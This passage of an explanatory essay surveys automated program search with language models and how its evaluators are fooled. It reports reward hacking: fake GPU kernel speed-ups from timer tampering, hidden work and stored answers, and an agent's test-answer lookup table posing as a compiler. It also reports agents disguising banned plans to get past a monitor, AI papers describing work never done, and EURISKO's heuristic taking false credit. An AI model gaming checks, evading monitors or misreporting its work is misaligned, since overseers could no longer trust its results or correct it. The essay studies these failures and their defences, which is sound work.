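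The comparisons at equal tokens probably underestimate evolution's leads over independent sampling. Oved and colleagues had only enough independent samples to match about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' budget, and at that point evolution was still improving while sampling had mostly levelled off. They ran the main experiment with GPT-5 mini, a small model. Claude Haiku 4.5, also small, gave the same split between the two mathematical tasks, but tests with a third model showed that the size of the lead also depends on the model. These results don't establish how much evolution adds to the strongest current models.

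Evolution did better than prompting alone in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which concerns programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. The paper reports ten runs of each method, with 64 proposals per run. The evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. The methods were matched on proposals rather than tokens, but prompting's early plateau suggests that a moderate number of extra samples would not have closed the gap.

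### How much machinery a search needs

Revising earlier programs can be useful even if islands and archives are not. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a method that keeps only the best program so far. In each round, the model proposes up to 512 separate edits to that program, and the best edited version replaces it if it scores at least as well.

This simple method, using an open model of 20 billion parameters, reached a total radius of 2.63598 on the circle problem, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. It took 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight chips. It also beat AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of numbers, it reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score.

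Beck and colleagues also compared it with repeated sampling, using the same number of responses from the model. It did better on the circle and Erdős problems, with no significant difference on the third. Both methods had the model edit a single program, so their token use was probably closer than in the experiments by Oved and colleagues. Beck and colleagues also tried adding mechanisms to encourage variety and combine solutions, and found that none was necessary.

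The code in the prompt may matter more than the search procedure. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that, of all the parts of a prompt, example code and its accompanying instructions had the most influence on the program a model wrote. They then used established optimization algorithms as examples in a search that kept one program and tried one revision at a time. Across two benchmark suites and three language models, this method had the best average rank in five of the six combinations, ahead of six published methods, some with much more elaborate searches.

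Changing how the problem is formulated can have an even larger effect. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound for an uncertainty inequality in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimize and to allow a wider class of functions. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. None of the three could have made this change during its search, because the formulation was part of the evaluator, which people had written and kept fixed.

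## How the automatic evaluator is fooled

An evaluator that stays fixed during a search makes the same mistakes throughout, and a search that tries thousands of candidates has thousands of chances to find one that benefits from a mistake. Even small random errors in the scores are a problem, because the candidate with the highest score is usually a good one whose score was also raised by chance.

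### Why the winning score is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The online reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each option is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and trusts the estimate can expect to be disappointed.

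In a search, the candidates also differ in what they are worth. Suppose that the evaluator reports

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

where the true value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a packing rule, the true value would be its performance over all the lists it will ever meet, and the error would come from the particular lists in the evaluator.

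| Candidates tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages about 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. True value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods for correcting such estimates. Here the correction is to halve the winner's score, but in practice nobody knows exactly how large the errors are.

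With errors like these, more search is still worthwhile, because the top scorer among 10,000 candidates is better than the top scorer among 100, even though its score exaggerates its quality more. A second test with fresh errors would reveal the exaggeration, since the top scorer among 100 would average only about 1.8 on it, down from 3.5. If the second test repeated the errors of the first, that candidate would score 3.5 again.

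### When a few errors are enormous

Normal errors are almost never very large. *Heavy-tailed* errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, and they can make the search itself useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

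where V is the true value, X is the error and t is a minimum score. As t rises, the candidates that reach it become worth no more, on average, than candidates picked at random, because nearly all of them owe their score to a huge error. If the errors have light enough tails, as normal errors do, and there is no upper limit on the true value, the average true value of the selected candidates keeps rising instead.

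A bug in an evaluator can have a similar effect. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug and receives a score of 100 regardless of its true value. Among 100 candidates, there is about a 10% chance that at least one triggers it, which lowers the winner's average true value from 1.8 to 1.6. Among 10,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly will, and the longer search gives a worse result because the winner's true value then averages 0, the same as a random candidate's.

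Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models, neural networks that rate text, and found that the distributions mostly looked normal. They acknowledge that errors and true values are probably not independent in practice. This dependence can make matters worse when the candidates are programs, because a program that gets its score from a bug may not do the task at all.

### GPU kernels that only look fast

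A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so several groups have built automated searches for them. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, the goal is to produce faster kernels for 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Its evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and then times the kernel.

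In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer produced GPU kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's for common operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that someone who examined the kernels had found a memory exploit that let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company confirmed the exploit, mentioned others in the benchmark's tasks, and apologized.

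The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such exploits can distort an average. It reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times without the tasks that had known loopholes. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In a plain average over 200 tasks, a single fake speed-up of 120 times adds about 0.6.

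Nvidia researchers found similar behaviour when they ran their own optimizing agents on a new benchmark of 235 problems. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, report that their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common types were:

| Type | What the submission does | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with less precise numbers than the task requires | 6.4% |
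| Tampering | Alters the code that measures the time | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Runs part of the calculation where the timer does not record it | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | Saves a correct result and returns it during the timed runs | 1.6% |

Lin and colleagues do not count lower precision as cheating when a problem does not need full precision and the results stay within tight tolerances. The 14.5% covers only what their checks caught, so the true share may be higher.

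*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) describes six other types of hack, identified while training a model to write kernels. In some, the submission leaves the real work to PyTorch and adds a custom kernel that only copies the result or adds zero to a number. In others, it never runs its custom kernel, or runs it and ignores the output. The task was to write a better kernel, but these submissions contain none that does useful work. Their output can still be correct in all these cases, so a correctness test will not find the problem.

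### Better scores without better programs

Counting known types of cheating misses programs that do well on the evaluator but badly elsewhere for some other reason. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the score the agent could see with a second score hidden from it, both in *SpecBench* and in an earlier study that it reprints, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

The earlier study used 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, where the goal is to write heuristics for tasks such as packing and scheduling. Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, each revised programs for 100 steps. For kernels, the visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. For ALE-Bench, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full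 set. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden score did not.

By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs counted as reward hacking. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

These percentages are not rates of deliberate cheating. A kernel can be faster on its own without measurably speeding up a model that spends most of its time on other operations. On ALE-Bench, the researchers describe the problem as overfitting to the visible test cases. But whatever the cause, the improvement is useless to someone who wants faster training or better schedules.

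SpecBench tests entire programs rather than single kernels. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel with 110,000. The agent receives a description and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The description requires such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

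Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests differed widely. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But code length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide into independent parts.

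Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Skill probably explains part of this difference, since a weak model may try in good faith to connect the features and fail. In one database, each feature worked alone, but the features did not share information about tables and columns. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Failures of this kind were far more common than deliberate exploits. The study's strongest models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the current leading ones, whose gaps may be smaller.

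The most blatant exploit came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

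More search did not reliably help. The typical gap never disappeared as the runs went on, and the worst gaps often grew. Extra steps can fix a real program, but they also give the agent more time to add patches that each satisfy one visible test.

### What held-out scores can catch

At Poolside, a company that trains coding models, one training run's score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, high enough for first place. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that scores on other benchmarks had not risen with it, so the staff suspected a hack and soon found one.

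But a held-out test can miss the same faults as the visible one. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, by their account under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points is much smaller than the median of 55 for unsupervised agents. In nearly all its failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so holding back part of that suite would not have exposed the fault.

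Showing the agent the harder tests narrows the gap on only some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. Richer tests help an agent that can build the right program but lacks the feedback to do so, and help much less if the agent cannot make the parts work together.

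A held-out test also becomes less reliable when people use it too often. If they run 100 finished programs on it and keep the best, the test becomes part of the search, and the winner's score is again too high. Testing fewer programs reduces this problem, and scoring the final winner on a new test avoids it.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also check a program by reading the code and looking for cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) observed explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code in programming tasks. According to Zhao and colleagues, language-model judges detected it better than held-out tests did. A judge can see that a program edits its own tests, even if the program would have passed without doing so.

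Judges still miss many hacks and errors. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a collection of 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of hack, of which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%. Lange and colleagues built judges for three kinds of kernel error. These were 73% to 82% accurate on sets of only 30 kernels each, half of them correct, so guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to discard bad candidates before a slow hardware test, which is how Lange and colleagues used the judges, but not to make a final decision.

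Using a judge during training makes its verdict part of the score, so the model can also learn to exploit the judge's flaws. *Steering RL Training* reports that the model did this to its monitor in some cases. The paper also reports that even inaccurate monitors reduced reward hacking, though less accurate ones did more harm to the model's coding ability.

### Stricter test environments

Better engineering can remove many loopholes. Lin and colleagues run each submission in a separate process, check that nothing has altered the timing functions, and vary the inputs so that stored answers become useless. For some programs, a formal proof can replace the correctness tests, though it does not cover speed.

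Lin and colleagues also calculate the minimum time each task can take. A processor that moves 8 terabytes per second needs at least a millisecond to move 8 gigabytes. If a kernel appears to do so in half a millisecond, either the measurement or the calculated limit is wrong. A kernel can legitimately beat the limit by using a regularity in the data, because the calculation uses only the data's size, not its values. The researchers therefore treat such a result as a reason to investigate.

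To prevent hidden work, the environment bans a feature that lets a graphics processor run several streams of work at once, which also rules out some legitimate optimizations. Lin and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because the large kernels they care about gain little from the feature. The environment's memory management can also put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage. Because the environment can block only the tricks its designers have thought of, a language-model judge also reads every submission.

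### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

Developers can have an agent search for exploits instead of waiting for them to appear. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first told three leading models to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323, or 16%, without seeing the evaluators' code. This rate measures the share of evaluators that were vulnerable, not how often an agent would cheat without being told to.

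The researchers then automated the repairs with three agents:

1. A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It can read the evaluator's code, which makes its attacks more precise.
2. A fixer changes the evaluator to block the attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new evaluator rejects its solution, the system discards the change.

The cycle repeats until the hacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. Fixers can share repairs between tasks that use the same testing code. The agents used Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers then attacked the repaired evaluators with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

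| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, its own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, its own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result is the most impressive, but it needed a correction. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. The fixers then blocked a standard way of submitting kernels that the reference solution did not use, and the final evaluator rejected every honest solution by the two models tested. The researchers showed the fixer these failures, and a further repair restored the pass rate for honest solutions to 92–98% without letting the attacks back in.

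Terminal Bench, whose tasks involve operating a computer through text commands, is harder to repair because each task needs its own checks. The loop can fix only the weaknesses that its hacker finds, and it was less effective against exploits that people had devised. Some tasks cannot be repaired this way. For example, one asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

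In one attack on KernelBench, the hacker got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times by slowing down the reference program. An agent that could not read the evaluator made 49 attempts at the same task and never used this trick. Reading the code therefore helped the loop find a weakness that ordinary trials would probably have missed, and an agent that can read its own evaluator during a search has the same advantage.

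### Asking the agent to review itself

In the study of KernelBench and ALE-Bench, Zhao and colleagues also tried *retrospection*. From time to time, the agent reviewed its changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it decided that it was, later prompts included the warning. The scores and tests stayed the same. The table gives the share of runs that counted as reward hacking.

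| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score worked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench. There is also no obvious reason why a probability of 15% should help with kernels when 10% and 20% do not, so the improvement may not be repeatable. An agent may recognize that it has switched off part of a calculation, but it has less evidence to judge by when a packing heuristic happens to suit the visible test cases. Even in the best case, more than half of the KernelBench runs still had a visible gain but no real gain.

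### Reading the winning code

A person who reads the winning program can notice an exploit that nobody had thought to test for, as happened with Sakana AI's kernels. Lin and colleagues require human review before any kernel becomes a new baseline on their benchmark, because new exploits still appear occasionally. This is manageable because only the fastest kernel for each problem needs review, out of about 4,000 that agents had submitted for 235 problems.

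Some of those submissions included machine code that the agent had compiled in advance, which a reader of the source cannot easily check. Length is a more common obstacle. A reader can see quite quickly that a supposed compiler consists mostly of stored answers. But only a reader who understands the whole design may notice a missing connection between features in a 30,000-line database where each feature looks reasonable.

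## Which steps people still carry out

People still do some of the jobs around an automated search, such as reading the winning program. The table divides the work into seven steps for runs aimed at an outside problem or a research question.

| Step | What systems now do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Propose questions and research plans | Choose nearly every problem |
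| Writing the evaluator | Find loopholes and repair them | Decide what to measure and build the test |
| Setting the search space | Choose methods freely within limits | Set budgets and ban shortcuts |
| Supplying starting ideas | Read the literature and form their own ideas | Sometimes assign directions |
| Watching the run | Check code before it runs, flag cheating | Confirm some of the flags, close new loopholes |
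| Judging the result | Check proofs and exact constraints | Judge whatever has no exact check |
| Deciding to use it | Very little | Decide |

### Choosing the problem

People still decide which part of the code a model should improve. A self-directed system would need only a broad goal, which it would break into tasks. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, thinks today's models cannot do this.

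ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for better training data, model designs and learning algorithms. It improved one component of language models by 0.97 points on a benchmark, against 0.34 for a human design. In New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, Xu Weixian, a researcher on the project, says that people always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas, and the system then explores quickly in that direction. Its developers also gave it a store of human knowledge, which it uses in every round.

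Models can propose their own research questions, with mixed results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those published by a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports almost the reverse. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The models proposed the tasks and methods that people went on to study, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

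The two studies cover different fields, and comparing ideas with later papers penalizes good ones that nobody else had. However, expert reviewers in *IdeaTaste*, who did not know which proposals came from models, gave the lowest ratings to those with no human counterpart, so probably few of these were good ideas that people had missed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognize a good research proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt confident judging both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed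 60% of the time, and the other models were close to the 50% expected by chance. With only 92 pairs, the benchmark cannot reliably rank the models.

Part of the gap between models and people comes from how the test works. Baig and colleagues report that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before any discussion. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over.

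The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Because the labels record preferences rather than the results of carrying out the proposals, a model's choice could be correct even when it differs from the researchers' choice.

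### Writing the evaluator

If there is an automatic score, a system can try many ideas instead of judging them in advance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe how far this can go and how much depends on the score. Working at Anthropic in 2026, they gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem, which was to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. On the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

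$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on held-out data, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents could invent new methods, while the people only tuned existing ones, so the comparison does not show what people could have done with the same freedom.

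The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to hacking, but the agents found several hacks that none of them had predicted:

- On a mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them label answers without learning anything from the weak teacher.
- On a coding task, they wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which programs came from the same model and how often that model was right.
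- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted correct labels from the scoring system. An agent could change one answer, leave all the others alone and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Patches to the environment led to new hacks. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, which made the last two hacks easier. They found that a cap suppressed the hacks only if it was extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. In label extraction, for example, a looser cap does little because each extra submission can reveal another label, and an agent can save its submissions for the labels it needs most. A cap of ten would also leave an agent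 that wasn't hacking with very little feedback.

The 0.97 came from the chat task, which the researchers chose because it was harder to hack. The figure is probably still somewhat too high, because the agents had tried many methods on the same test data. The winning method's success on the mathematics and coding data is stronger evidence, since those data were not used to develop it. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on code.

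Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Agents already do part of that job, as in the loop described earlier, where one agent attacks an evaluator and another repairs it. But building a good test from scratch still takes people a long time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, a benchmark for choosing experiments, took about 30 hours to design and build. Both people and AI systems then tried to break the tasks.

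### Setting the search space

FunSearch could change one function, which its users had to choose. Newer agents can often use any method they can program, so people limit them mainly through budgets and prohibitions. Wen and colleagues first made their agents follow a fixed sequence of steps, but dropped it because it made results worse. The sequence had led agents to run full experiments before using a small test to check whether an idea's main assumption was true.

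An agent can also narrow the search space by itself, as one did on the circle-packing problem that AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve worked on, but with 27 circles instead of 26. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes an agent, built on Claude, that received a benchmark and no algorithm. A packing has 81 unknown numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The agent noticed that once the centres are fixed, it can calculate the best radii exactly, because the conditions on them are all of simple forms such as

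$$r_i + r_j \le d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two centres. Its program therefore searched only over the 54 coordinates.

The program found a packing whose radii add up to 2.685979, beating the record of 2.685350 that had stood since 2011. The gain is only 0.023%, but anyone can check it with a short script that confirms no circle crosses the edge and none of the 351 pairs overlap. The agent matched the records for smaller numbers of circles and fell short on larger ones.

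Cognizant's team then ran every version of the agent's program 50 times. The first version, which had cost $2.48 to produce, already found the record packing in five runs (10%). After about $12 more of revision, the program found it in seven (14%). This difference could easily be chance, though Cognizant presents it as a gain in reliability.

### Supplying starting ideas

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, nine agents that were each given a different direction improved faster and finished with a higher score than nine that chose their own. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. Vague directions worked best. When Claude generated a pool of specific ideas in advance, results were much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work.

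*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found no such benefit from human guidance. It covered ten bad behaviours that public benchmarks already measure in language models, such as deception and going along with a user's false beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could read one another's results and a shared literature survey.

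The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. In all ten cases, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on a held-out benchmark.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for comparison, covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours of search on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. But the people could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

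A second experiment is more informative about starting ideas. Thirty runs each began from one of the human ideas, and another 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Assigning different human ideas to five agents in the same team did not help either. These results may differ from the earlier one because the agents used a newer model, or because the literature survey already gave every run plenty of human ideas. Wen and colleagues also had only one team of each kind, so luck may have played a part.

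Claude Opus 4.8, which powered these agents, scored close to chance on *TASTE*. The two results are compatible, because an agent that can test 150 methods can find ones that work without predicting them in advance. Models are also becoming more efficient at choosing what to test. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had models and 24 human experts design experiments, and used the same coding agent to run them all. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. Each task had a fixed problem and quick, automatic scoring, the conditions in which agents have the greatest advantage.

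### Watching the run

Some runs now last for days. Wen and colleagues' agents ran for five days, and AIDE², a system that rewrites its own code, ran for eight. Following every step would take a person at least as long, so researchers use other models to do much of the monitoring.

In Chen and colleagues' system, a monitor checked the code for each method before it ran, and rejected any that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a third looked for cheating that the first two had missed, which led to 39 confirmed cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents had tried to disguise a banned plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as results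 came from cheating.

The 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the agents and their monitors may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Jaffe and Sherburn involved people more, having them check every case of cheating that the automatic auditor flagged, which removes false alarms but does not reveal cases that the auditor missed.

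### Judging the result

Checking a circle packing takes a fraction of a second, but checking most results requires more judgement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. People edited one of the write-ups to make it easier to read.

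People therefore did little during most of these runs, but more before and after them. OpenAI selected the problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. It also released Lean versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check. Mathematicians have to read the rest. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI acknowledged that some of those results could contain errors and promised to fix any quickly.

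Readers also can't easily tell from a finished paper how much people contributed. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts.

In experimental science, a reader may not be able to trust an AI system's account of what it did. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. The most common failure was that systems described work they had not done. Some also gave figures that contradicted their own logs,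 and in 21 cases a system narrowed the problem without saying so.

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge in this test and one of the nine systems being judged. It produced more of the papers that passed the integrity check than any other system. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The exact failure rate is therefore uncertain, but a person can confirm a contradiction between a paper and its log.

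Newer models have not solved the problem. In OpenAI's own safety evaluation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

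The main difficulty in checking software is often the amount of code. Schlak reports that AI writes more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, and that the developers have to check it line by line because too much of it does not work. In a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, the software company Smart Bear found that reviewers spotted fewer defects per line once a change exceeded a few hundred lines. These reviewers were reading their colleagues' code, so the finding may not apply to AI-written programs, which can look tidy even when they are wrong.

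Chen and colleagues reduced the reading by having each agent write a short paper about its method before it saw any results. A person can read the paper instead of the code, but then has to trust the monitor that compares the two. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking their agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if training rewards only results, since agents might then find methods that work but nobody can understand.

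Errors are hardest to find in research that has no clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. Researchers would then be confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such research, because they picked failures that benchmarks could already measure.

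### Deciding to use it

In all of these research runs, people decided whether to put the system's result into service, often after a trial in the intended setting. Such a trial can contradict the benchmark result. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, and adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. The method relied on the model's own preferences between pairs of answers, and on the production data these were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of getting these preferences from the model might have helped.

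Chen and colleagues came closer to a usable result. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples, but it had to improve only the behaviours in the audit. Even if the model had scored 72%, Anthropic would still have had to test the rest of its behaviour before releasing it.

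## Systems that rewrite their own code

A system that rewrites its own code can adopt any new version that passes some check, which automates even the decision to use a result. Two early designs used very different checks. EURISKO kept whatever its own scoring rated highly, while the Gödel machine, which exists only in theory, accepts a change only after proving that it is useful.

### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

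The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976. His previous program, the Automated Mathematician, had explored mathematical concepts by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, that it could not alter. In EURISKO, one heuristic could rewrite another. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a game called Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. A fleet it designed won the American championship in 1981, and another won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat supervised the runs, going through the program's results and weeding out bad ideas, and he estimated that about 60% of the credit for the first win was his.

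One heuristic that EURISKO created soon reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not see why at first. He then found that it had discovered nothing itself, but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Ordinary safeguards were little help because the heuristics could edit EURISKO's code, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

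### A machine that requires proof

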